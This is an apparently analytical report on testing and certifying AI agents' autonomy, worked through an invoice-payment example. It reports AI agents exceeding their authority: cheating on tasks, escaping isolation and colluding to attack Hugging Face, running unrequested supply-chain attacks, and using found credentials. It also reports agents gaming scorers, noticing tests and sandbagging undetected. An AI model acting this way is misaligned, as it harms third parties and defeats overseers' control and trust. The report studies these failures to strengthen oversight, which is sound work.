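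Feng and colleagues propose a test that finds out how much help an agent needs. In an assisted evaluation, a user stands by to help the agent on request. This user can be a person or another AI agent. The tester chooses a pass mark, T, and then works through these steps:

1. Run the agent on the tasks without any help. If it reaches T, it can work at level 5, with the user only observing.
2. If it falls short, run the tasks again with the user approving or rejecting actions, as at level 4. If that is not enough, the user also gives the kind of advice that belongs to level 3, and so on until the agent reaches T.
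3. Use the record of the user's involvement to assign a level.

Suppose the company sets T at 99% and tests the agent on 1,000 invoices. The agent gets 962 right alone and 981 right when a clerk can approve or reject its payments. When the clerk also answers questions about delivery charges, it gets 994 right, so the test places it at level 3. To save time, the tester can start at the level that seems most likely and move up or down from there.

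The result depends heavily on the pass mark. At 95%, the same agent would have passed alone and reached level 5. Six errors in 1,000 are also consistent with a true error rate of nearly 1.2%, so this trial doesn't quite establish that the agent is right 99% of the time. The method treats a misspelt reference and a payment to a stranger as equal failures, unless the company sets a separate pass mark for dangerous errors.

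A user standing by in a test will probably pay more attention than a clerk at the end of the month. The company should therefore repeat the test with the people who will do the supervising, during their normal work. Feng and colleagues only sketch the method and don't report a trial of it.

### When an agent recognises a test

More trials won't help if an agent behaves differently in trials than in real work. An AI model might recognize a test from invented supplier names, unusually tidy invoices or a bank that never replies. If it then works more carefully than usual, 15,000 error-free payments put a bound on its error rate in tests but not in real work.

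Agents can also score well without doing the job as intended. Metavert reports that METR could not produce a robust time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and links this to the model's cheating. METR uses automated searches and human reviewers to look for cheating before it publishes a result. Rabanser and colleagues warn that agents may look up a benchmark's answers online. Similarly, when a company tests an invoice agent on old invoices, the agent could find the correct payments in the ledger. The company should hide every record created after the invoice arrived.

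Planted invoices are the easiest test for an agent to recognise, so they should use real suppliers' layouts and arrive through the usual portal. Running the agent alongside clerks gives it fewer clues because the invoices are real, but it may still recognise the test if the payment system never confirms a payment. To check whether the agent behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested, the company can give it the same invoices twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without. If it makes more mistakes without the signs, its test record overstates its competence. If the results match, the agent may still be responding to subtler clues in both versions.

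Checking a random sample of real payments after release avoids most of this problem, provided the agent can't tell which payments are in the sample. If a clerk carefully re-examines 60 a week and finds no errors in the first 3,000, the company can estimate that the agent's error rate in real work is below about one in 1,000. That takes about a year, and each check happens after the agent has sent the money.

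## Whether skilled agents stay within their authority

A trial on old invoices shows how often an agent pays the right amount to the right account, but not what it will do when the payment system rejects a payment and a manager's password is stored in a shared folder.

One view is that accidents come mainly from unreliable agents, which misread documents or fail at a job they managed yesterday, so autonomy should depend on proof of competence. Rabanser and colleagues' results lend this some support, because newer models completed more tasks and broke fewer rules. Critics reply that skill at a task is weak evidence that an agent will stay within its authority, and that a skilled agent does more damage when it doesn't. Both sides can cite the deletion of a database by Replit's agent and the disputed interruption involving Kiro, because in both cases it is hard to separate poor work from overreach.

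Suppose two agents each have 80 invoices to pay, and the payment system blocks one payment because a clerk has put the supplier on hold. The first agent respects the hold but misreads the amount on another invoice. The second finds the manager's password, lifts the hold and pays all 80 invoices correctly. A count of correct payments would rank the second agent higher.

Competence at a task therefore differs from adherence to authority, which is how reliably an agent does only what it is allowed to do, even when that leaves the job unfinished.

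### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: honest mistakes, overeager help, planted instructions, and a model with aims of its own. Honest mistakes are the only one of these that greater competence should clearly reduce.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what its action will affect, for instance by treating a shared resource as a test copy. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on the system, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to someone else. A more competent agent would check who owned the job, or ask.

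An overeager agent understands the goal but takes steps the user would not approve. In another case from the log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and searched settings files for other credentials without asking. Skill can make this worse, because a weak agent might have given up at the error, while a strong one is more likely to find a working credential and know how to use it. Judging what the user would accept is also a skill, but a count of finished tasks doesn't measure it.

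Anthropic blames overeagerness for three other incidents, in which agents deleted shared branches of code, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change a live database. But the deletion followed a misread instruction, so it isn't always clear whether an agent was overeager or made an honest mistake.

General ability does not protect an agent from planted instructions, as GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results in Trajectory Labs' tests showed. Training aimed at the problem seems to work better. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI used an automated attacker to train GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The security company Gray Swan then tested Astra and Sol with 1,810 attacks. Given 15 attempts per scenario, an attacker succeeded against Astra 8.5% of the time and against Sol 27.0% of the time. A fraudster can easily send 15 invoices,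 so even the lower figure is too high for an agent that releases payments on its own.

Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see models with aims of their own in practice. If an agent did have such aims, competence at its job would not reduce the danger and might help it hide what it was doing. Competence could also make test results misleading. When OpenAI prompted Astra to do badly in tests on purpose, the model could do so without the monitors noticing.

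### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face while taking an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. An unreleased research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, drove most of the activity. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that Sol accounted for about 5%.

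METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) contains the full findings of three outside investigators, including Greenblatt. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

Many of the agents had an impossible task. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents soon found a way to produce the expected answers without doing the work, but they believed that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained the answers. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so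 the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

This is strong evidence that an agent can be skilled and still exceed its authority. Less skilled agents would have failed the same impossible tasks without reaching anyone else's computers. Adherence also varied between agents, as success on ordinary tasks does. Some agents that came across the plan called it unethical and refused to take part, while others put aside their doubts when another agent told them to go ahead.

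Those who put competence first can reply that the agents were wrong about the scorer and failed to stop when a task was impossible, which are both failures of competence in a broad sense. OpenAI now trains models to identify broken tasks and either ask for clarification or stop. However, the usual success rate would not reveal a failure to stop, because an agent that cheats successfully scores higher than one that stops. For example, an agent in the accounts department might be told to balance an account when one invoice is missing. It can report the gap or invent an entry, but only the invented entry makes the account balance.

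The test was also very different from office work. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack computer systems, reduced their safeguards, and let some of them reason for an unusually long time. It later found that the tendency to break into surrounding systems could fall more than 100-fold when a model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. The independent investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR says nothing important to the report's conclusions is missing except where the report notes it.

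### The UK's tests of scope

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested whether OpenAI's models would go beyond the scope of a simulated security exercise. It counted how often they completed a supply chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) that nobody had asked for. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The test involved no live systems, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block this behaviour.

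The figures count only completed attacks, so they reflect both a model's willingness to attack and its ability to succeed. Sol may have had a lower rate partly because it was less able to complete the attacks it started. The result is therefore better evidence that skill increases the damage than that skill makes a model more willing to overstep. The figures also cover only three models from one company, which is too few to establish a trend.

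Astra also improved on its predecessors in one way by often asking for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company that requires agents to get confirmation before acting should therefore make sure that no automatic message could be mistaken for consent.

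Clear instructions made a large difference. OpenAI includes earlier results from AISI, in which Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only two of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. A company should therefore write down what its agent may not do. Some attacks still occurred, however, and with so few observed, the true rate could be above one in 100.

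According to AISI, the main limitation is that a model may act differently once it notices signs of a simulation. Astra often considered whether it was in a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in it. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that it was in a simulation, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

But models have also overstepped outside simulations. AISI found that agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during an earlier test, in which it had given them live internet access to download tools. The instructions had named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. OpenAI reports that two of the 19 events involved Sol and the rest another company's models. In some earlier incidents, models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated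 before they overstepped. An agent's belief that it is in a test therefore gives outsiders little protection.

Later in September, OpenAI shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* attributes the decision to this kind of behaviour. If so, OpenAI required adherence for release regardless of the model's skill.

### Overreach in everyday work

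Evidence from ordinary work suggests the opposite. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplace applications such as email, project management and sales software. The tests used vague instructions and confusing permissions to induce mistakes, but every task could be done safely. Without special instructions, Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as a data disclosure or an unauthorized transaction, in 18.8% of tests, compared with 3.4% for Astra.

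OpenAI also took 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff and had each model continue the work with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
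|---|---|---|
| Completed an unrequested attack in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attacked an off-limits system planted in a very hard security test | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Unintended outcomes in office work, with the default rules on asking for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

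Apart from AISI's simulation, all of these are OpenAI's tests of its own models. Astra did better in every one. OpenAI attributes the improvement to training throughout the model's development, including training that penalises cheating and unauthorized actions. These results count against any claim that more skilled models must overreach more, but they don't show that skill produced the restraint, because OpenAI trained for both.

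Of the three versions of GPT-5.6, Sol scored highest on a test of professional medical knowledge, followed by Terra and then Luna. With the default rules on asking for approval, Sol also had the highest rate of unintended outcomes in office work, at 8.0%, compared with 7.2% for Luna and 5.7% for Terra. Restraint did not rise with ability in this comparison, though the gaps are small and a medical test is only a rough guide to general skill.

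The drop in serious flags may also overstate the improvement. The monitor relied on the model's written reasoning to judge whether it had overstepped, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Astra also showed signs of recognising that it was being tested in 9.6% of the coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

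The monitor flagged one kind of overreach, searching for credentials, more often in Astra than in Sol. Anthropic's example of overeager help involved the same behaviour. In another flagged task, a user wanted an hourly helper that would repair failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the company's chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions and scheduled it to run. Astra did what the user had asked, but it also removed the limits that would have contained a later mistake.

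The results for unauthorized transactions matter most to an accounts department. Under the default rules, Astra made an unauthorized transaction in 4.3% of the tests, compared with 7.4% for Sol. OpenAI designed the tests to be difficult, so the rate in normal use should be much lower. But 4.3% is still too high for a company to rely on the model alone to stay within its authority.

### More skill, more damage

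Models have become more skilled since October. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. Sol had failed every time. A typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

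AISI had asked the models to break in during this test, so the results measure skill, not whether the models exceed their authority. The network was small and had no security staff, and the models' safeguards were off. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public in November with stricter safeguards against risky cyber requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Those safeguards make misuse harder, but they don't show that the model stays within its authority in other work.

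The two trends combine in the expected loss from overreach, a × D, where a is the chance that an agent exceeds its authority during a task and D is the average damage when it does. This loss is in addition to the loss from ordinary errors. Astra had a little under half as many serious flags as Sol, but if its greater skill more than doubled the damage from each incident, its expected loss from overreach would be no lower than Sol's.

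In the accounts department, overreach can cost more than mistakes. An agent that gets one payment in 5,000 wrong, at £2,000 each, loses an average of 40p per payment. If it also uses a password it has found to change a supplier's bank details once in 50,000 payments, at £200,000 each time, that adds an average of £4 per payment. Halving the agent's error rate would reduce the average loss only from £4.40 to £4.20. A trial of 15,000 payments would have a 74% chance of including no overreach.

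An agent's skill also affects how well the other safeguards work. The Hugging Face agents got past technical barriers that OpenAI had tested, and AISI warns that isolation may become less reliable as models get better at escaping it. A company that installs a more capable agent should therefore test again whether it can get around its limits, even if the previous agent never tried.

### Measuring adherence to authority

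Whether an agent stays within scope can be measured much like any other competence. AISI gives each of its security tasks a defined scope and a set of rules, and its staff read the transcripts for breaches. *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026) defines cheating as an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that a model takes to achieve the task's goal. Every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, and Sol tried to in 12.6% of tests. Zhang and colleagues also measured overstepping directly, by giving agents more access than they were authorized to use.

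A company can do the same with its own work by putting the agent in situations where it cannot finish the job within its authority. The payment system might refuse a payment while the manager is away, or a folder might contain a password meant for someone else. The agent passes if it stops or asks for help. Ordinary invoices show little about whether an agent stays within its authority, because an agent that can finish the job as instructed has no reason to look for another way.

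Suppose the agent passes 500 varied tests of this kind. By the rule of three, it would overstep in at most about one such situation in 167. If one real payment in 300 creates such a situation, the agent would overstep at most about once in 50,000 payments. To show the same limit from ordinary work, the company would need 150,000 payments without a breach, which would take five years of records. The calculation assumes that the estimate of one in 300 is right and that the tests are as tempting as real obstacles.

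It also depends on the agent not recognising the tests. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Apollo therefore treated the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as weak evidence either way. As with planted invoices, the company should make the tests realistic, and its checks after release should cover the agent's system logs as well as its payments.

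An agent that respects one boundary may not respect another. OpenAI and AISI both gave Astra very hard security tasks. It never attacked the off-limits system in OpenAI's test, but it frequently attacked outside software in AISI's. Similarly, an agent that respects a hold on a supplier might still use a password it comes across, so the company has to test both. AISI adds that it can use its methods to look for failures that resemble past incidents, but finding new kinds remains an unsolved problem.

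An agent could pass every test by refusing to do anything difficult, so the share of work it finishes matters here too. The clerks who write the tests also need clear rules. If the company has never said whether the agent may call a supplier, they cannot tell whether a call was a breach.

Much of the disagreement disappears if competence includes stopping at the limits of one's authority. Those who want proof of competence can then also ask for proof that an agent stops at those limits, but they cannot infer this from a low error rate on payments.

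Certification therefore needs separate evidence of task reliability and adherence to authority, with a separate pass mark for each. Averaging the two would let thousands of correct payments outweigh one use of a manager's password. If an agent has made 15,000 correct payments but nobody has tested how it responds to a refusal, it may be qualified to release small payments through a login that can do nothing else, but not to hold a login that can also edit the supplier file. An agent that always respects its limits but gets one payment in 50 wrong can keep its access to the invoices while drafting payments for a clerk to check.

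## What a certificate should cover and who should issue it

A company that has tested whether its agent is accurate and stays within its limits needs a record of the results that others can rely on. Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Each certificate applies to one combination of model, prompts and tools in one environment.

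### How an agent would get an autonomy certificate

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body issue the certificate. This could be a government agency such as AISI, a non-profit organisation such as METR, or a private company. The developer would give this certifier a working copy of the agent for private testing and an autonomy case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. Feng and colleagues model the autonomy case on the safety case, which California already requires from makers of driverless cars.

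The certifier then runs its own tests. If the agent behaves as the developer claims, the certifier issues a certificate for that level. If not, the developer can revise the agent or the case and try again. The certificate stays with the agent's descriptive data so that other developers and agents can look it up.

Suppose a vendor wants a level 4 certificate for an invoice agent that needs a clerk's approval for any payment above £500. The autonomy case might describe the confirmation gate and include records of 1,000 large payments, all of which waited for approval. The certifier could test the gate by marking invoices as urgent, leaving approval requests unanswered, or rejecting a payment to see whether the agent tries again by another route. The agent fails if any large payment goes out without a clerk's approval.

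Feng and colleagues expect certificates to help testers decide where to look. Testers would focus on how a level 4 or 5 agent plans long tasks, and on how a level 2 or 3 agent decides when to ask for human input. Certificates would also help people who combine several agents, since a system made up only of level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while level 5 agents may communicate so little that people struggle to steer or audit the system.

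### Why an autonomy certificate does not show competence

An autonomy certificate sets the maximum level of autonomy for an agent, but it does not show that the agent performs well at that level. For example, an invoice agent that consults a clerk about every supplier but misreads half the amounts could pass the tests for level 3.

Feng and colleagues suggest that a developer could use a level 3 certificate to support a safety claim, because the agent will ask for advice before acting in a high-stakes situation. But asking helps only if the person answers well, and the testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation comes closer to measuring competence, but they use the result to choose or verify a level, and the certificate records no error rate.

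A competence certificate would add the job, the conditions, the measured error rate, and what the agent does when it cannot finish the job within its authority. It should also list the limits that make the remaining errors tolerable. Here is an invented certificate for the invoice agent.

| Part of the certificate | Entry |
|---|---|
| Job | Release payments for invoices that match an order |
| Excluded | Changing bank details, deleting records, writing to outsiders |
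| Highest level | Level 4: releases these payments alone and passes all others to a clerk |
| Domain | Typed invoices in English and pounds, up to £500, from established suppliers, for delivered orders |
| Version | The exact model, prompt, tools and logins that the company tested |
| Accuracy | 15,000 payments compared with suppliers' statements, none wrong: at most one in 5,000 |
| Domain check | 300 planted invoices from outside the domain, all blocked: at most one in 100 gets through |
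| Adherence to authority | 500 varied obstacles, no breach: at most one breach in 167 |
| Limits relied on | £25,000 a day; a login that cannot edit the supplier file |
| Checks after release | A clerk re-examines 60 random payments a week |
| Lapses | After 12 months, on any unplanned change of version, on a third error in a year's random checks, or on a first breach of authority |
| Signed by | The finance director, with the vendor's test results attached |

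A manager can use these entries to compare the cost of errors with the cost of checking. The company pays 20,000 ordinary small invoices a year, and at most four of those payments should be wrong. The domain check should miss at most 50 of the 5,000 unusual small invoices, and at the earlier error rate of one in 50, one of those payments would be wrong. Five wrong payments at £200 each would cost £1,000 a year, whereas checking all 20,050 payments would cost about £20,000.

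Each limit in the certificate holds only if the test cases were independent and the agent did not treat them differently from real work, so the certificate should also record how many suppliers the invoices came from and how the testers disguised the planted ones. A second company could reuse the results on obstacles if it runs the same version of the agent with the same logins, but it would need to test accuracy on its own invoices.

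### When a certificate should lapse

Under Feng and colleagues' proposal, a change to the agent's technical specification or its environment can invalidate the certificate. For example, a new tool that edits a database creates new situations in which the agent should ask for approval. The developer then repeats the procedure with an updated agent and case, though the certifier may review a minor update faster.

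What counts as a change is not always obvious. An agent that learns from stored corrections, as Weber and Taneja's does, changes slightly every day. If every correction voided the certificate, it would never last a day, but if none did, the agent could become very different from the version that passed the tests. The company could freeze the agent's memory between renewals, or retest the agent on a fixed set of old invoices whenever its memory changes. A vendor may also update a model that it runs on its own computers, so the contract should require it to announce updates and let customers stay on the tested version for a while.

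A fixed end date protects against changes that nobody notices, such as a supplier's new invoice layout or a new kind of fraud. A simple model shows how to choose the date. Suppose unnoticed changes happen λ times a year, and each one adds losses at a rate of K pounds a year until the next renewal finds it. If the certificate lasts T years, a change goes unnoticed for T/2 years on average, so it costs K × T/2. With renewals at C pounds each, the total yearly cost is roughly

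λ × K × T/2 + C/T,

which is lowest when

T = √(2C / (λ × K)).

Suppose a renewal costs £2,000 and a harmful change happens once every two years. If the change raises the error rate on the 20,000 ordinary payments from one in 5,000 to one in 50, it adds about £80,000 a year in losses, and the best interval between renewals is just under four months. But the weekly random checks would normally find a third error within about three weeks of such a change, so the end date matters mainly for smaller changes. For example, a rise to one in 1,000 adds only £3,200 a year, and the best interval is about 19 months. Twelve months is therefore a cautious choice with random checks, but much too long without them.

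Bad results should end a certificate early. If an agent makes one error in 5,000 payments, as certified, a year of random checks covering about 3,100 payments has less than a 3% chance of finding three errors, so a third error is good evidence that the agent is worse than certified. A breach of authority needs a stricter rule. If the agent uses someone else's password once, the company should suspend the certificate that day and find out why.

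### Authority that changes between renewals

A yearly review is a slow way to respond to something that happened this morning. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that a control program should continually recalculate what an agent may do from the evidence that still applies. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ),

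where Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. The two conditions can come apart. If suppliers start sending photographs of invoices in June, the results of a March trial on typed invoices are still genuine, but they do not apply to the photographs.

Evidence that passes both conditions supports claims about the agent, such as "pays typed invoices correctly". A policy then converts those claims into permissions, limits and approval requirements. The resulting authority can never exceed a ceiling set by the person or organisation the agent works for. In Shajari's main example, a severe market disruption makes a trading agent's test results inapplicable even though the agent hasn't changed. The program can respond by cutting the agent's position limits, requiring a person's approval, or allowing it only to make recommendations. The agent can regain its authority when suitable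 evidence is available again.

Shajari also covers actions that have been authorized but not yet carried out. The program numbers each version of the agent's authority and attaches the current number to every action it authorizes. Suppose it authorizes an order under version 41, then reduces the agent's trading limit before the order goes out. The current version becomes 42, and the enforcement point rejects the order. The same rule would help the accounts department if the agent queued a £450 payment at nine o'clock and the supplier reported at five past nine that someone had broken into its email. The report would change the agent's authority, so the payment system would refuse the queued payment.

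Shajari tested the design only in simulated trading, with prepared scenarios, and accepts that the results do not show that it prevents harm in other fields. The design also depends on someone or something detecting the change, such as a new invoice layout, so that evidence from the old layouts can be withdrawn.

The US Food and Drug Administration has another way to avoid a full review of every update to a medical device. It reviews a "predetermined change control plan" as part of the manufacturer's original application. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, their likely effect, and the methods for developing, validating and introducing them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined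 Change Control Plans* (2024) notes that this may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve.

A plan for the invoice agent might allow the company to add a supplier's new layout after 200 correct test payments. It might also allow a minor model update after the agent has repeated all the accuracy and obstacle tests. It should exclude a higher payment limit or a new payment tool, since either would change how much harm a mistake can do. If the plan covered "any improved model", the vendor would decide whether a new model was good enough, which is the certifier's job.

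| | Renewal (Feng and colleagues) | Continuous authorization (Shajari) | Pre-approved change plan (FDA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A change to the agent or its environment | A change that affects the supporting evidence or the policy | A change that the plan lists |
| Who decides | The certifier | A program applying a policy | The manufacturer, using methods the regulator has reviewed |
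| Speed | Slow, except for minor updates | Almost immediate | As fast as the tests allow |
| Main weakness | Hard to use for agents that change often | Misses changes that nobody detects | Covers only changes that someone foresaw |

The company can use all of them together. The certificate sets the agent's maximum authority, the control program lowers that authority as soon as a condition fails, and the change plan lets the agent regain it after a routine update. Any change that the plan does not list goes back to the certifier.

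### Who could issue the certificate

The certifier needs to understand both the model and the work, have access to the evidence, and be willing to refuse a certificate. It also helps if the certifier stands to lose something from a wrong decision.

| Certifier | Knowledge of the model | Knowledge of the work | Access | Independence | Cost of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best | Little | Everything about the model, few customer records | Weak: it sells the agent | Depends on its contracts |
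| Deploying company | Limited | Best | Its own records, little of the model's inner workings | Mixed: it wants the savings | Usually the first to lose money |
| Individual user | Least | Good for their own tasks | What appears on the screen | Weak: they want to finish the job | The employer often pays |
| Private auditor | Good, if it hires experts | What the client shows it | Set by contract or law | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Reputation, and some liability |
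| Insurer | Moderate | Claims from many customers | What it demands before offering cover | Fairly strong | It pays covered claims |
| Public body | Depends on its staff | Little about any one company | Can have legal powers | Strong commercially, weaker politically | Rarely pays |

The developer can run tests that nobody else can, such as comparing a model's private reasoning with its actions. But it profits when customers give the agent more freedom. Anthropic's test of its own automated reviewer involved a similar conflict of interest.

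The deploying company has the invoices and can check which payments were right. It also loses its own money if it certifies a poor agent, so it has a good reason to be careful. That reason disappears when the harm falls on other people. A company whose agent screens job applicants saves on staff and may never hear from the good candidates the agent rejected, so it should not be the only judge of whether the agent is fit to screen them.

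Individual users are poorly placed to certify an agent for anyone else. They know what they want done, but they see little of how the agent works, and many loosen its limits to avoid interruptions. Their complaints and corrections are still worth collecting as evidence.

An outside auditor can compare many agents and has no product of its own to sell. But the client usually chooses and pays the auditor, so a strict auditor may not get the next contract, even if the fee is the same whatever it finds. An insurer has a stronger reason to be accurate, because it pays when a certified agent sends £200,000 to a stranger. However, it needs claims data to set a price, and there have been few claims involving agents so far. It may also respond to uncertainty by excluding the worst losses from the policy, which would leave it little reason to investigate them.

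A public body could demand records and suspend an agent across a whole industry. But it would struggle to learn every company's business, and it may have to rely on the developer to explain the model.

### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has long relied on developers to help certify their own products. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes some of an aircraft maker's employees to make findings on its behalf, and Boeing employees did this for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor.

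The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with members from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, concluded in its October 2019 report that extensive delegation does not make aircraft unsafe if the regulator stays properly involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Information about the program had reached separate groups in fragments, so none of them could easily see what it meant for the whole aircraft.

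In its final report, from September 2020, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure gave further evidence of pressure inside Boeing. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA said they perceived potential "undue pressure". The committee also described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation. Official guidance was based on pilots responding within four seconds. Boeing did not give the FAA the test result.

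That assumption, like the assumption that a clerk catches half of an agent's mistakes, made a dangerous failure look manageable because a person would step in. Congress passed a law in December 2020 that stops the FAA from delegating findings about critical design features until it has checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. An AI vendor could likewise do most of the testing for a certificate, provided the certifier understands the most dangerous functions and sees measurements of how well the supervising staff perform.

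AI agents would also be harder to certify than aircraft, because thousands of pilots will fly the same aircraft design in broadly similar ways, whereas two customers may give the same agent completely different jobs.

### What laws and voluntary schemes cover now

Illinois was the first state to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers.

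The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audit for developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. (These details come from the text the Senate passed, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no later amendment.) The audits begin in 2028. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must get all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require auditors to read it on site and can restrict their notes. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

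The auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage or loss, in one incident. It covers theft by a model that acts without meaningful human oversight, but only on that scale. An auditor could therefore approve a developer whose model regularly pays the wrong supplier when used as an invoice agent.

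California signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that concern auditors. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems and models. The agency must consider their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence, and prepare procedures for suspending them. No developer or user has to hire one, so *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary.

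The law's liability rules changed a great deal during drafting. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that gave civil immunity for harm from a certified model. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises another early version, which would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim. That is a better rule for certificates too, because immunity would give a developer less reason to repair a fault it had discovered but the certifier had missed.

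The second law, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises, creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029. After that, only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers, and anyone can report misconduct. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft offered stronger protection by also barring them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

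Developers have also made voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to letting evaluators from outside organisations work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see far more of a model than a visiting auditor could, but they would not see how a customer's accounts department uses it.

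The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on a different part of the problem, the identity and authorization of agents. Its 2026 concept paper, which Shajari cites, treats both as still needing standards. A standard identity would let a payment system confirm that a certificate belongs to the agent presenting it, but it would not show that the agent can read an invoice.

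Private schemes come closer to certifying agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines certification with insurance, publishes a standard for agents called AIUC-1, which covers security, safety and reliability, among other things. A buyer can learn a good deal about a product from an auditor's review and technical tests. But the certificate applies to the vendor's product, so the buyer still has to find out whether the agent can handle the buyer's own suppliers, limits and staff.

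| Scheme | Status | What it examines | Does it cover an agent's autonomy in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | Compulsory from 2028 | A large developer's compliance | No |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary | Verifiers, who then assess AI systems | Only if someone commissions such an assessment |
| California AB 1405 | Compulsory for the auditors it covers from 2029 | Auditors' conduct and independence | No |
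| White House accord | Voluntary | Developers' controls | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Promised | Developers' work on their models | Not in customers' businesses |
| NIST's work | Standards in preparation | Agents' identity and authorization | It could help enforce limits |
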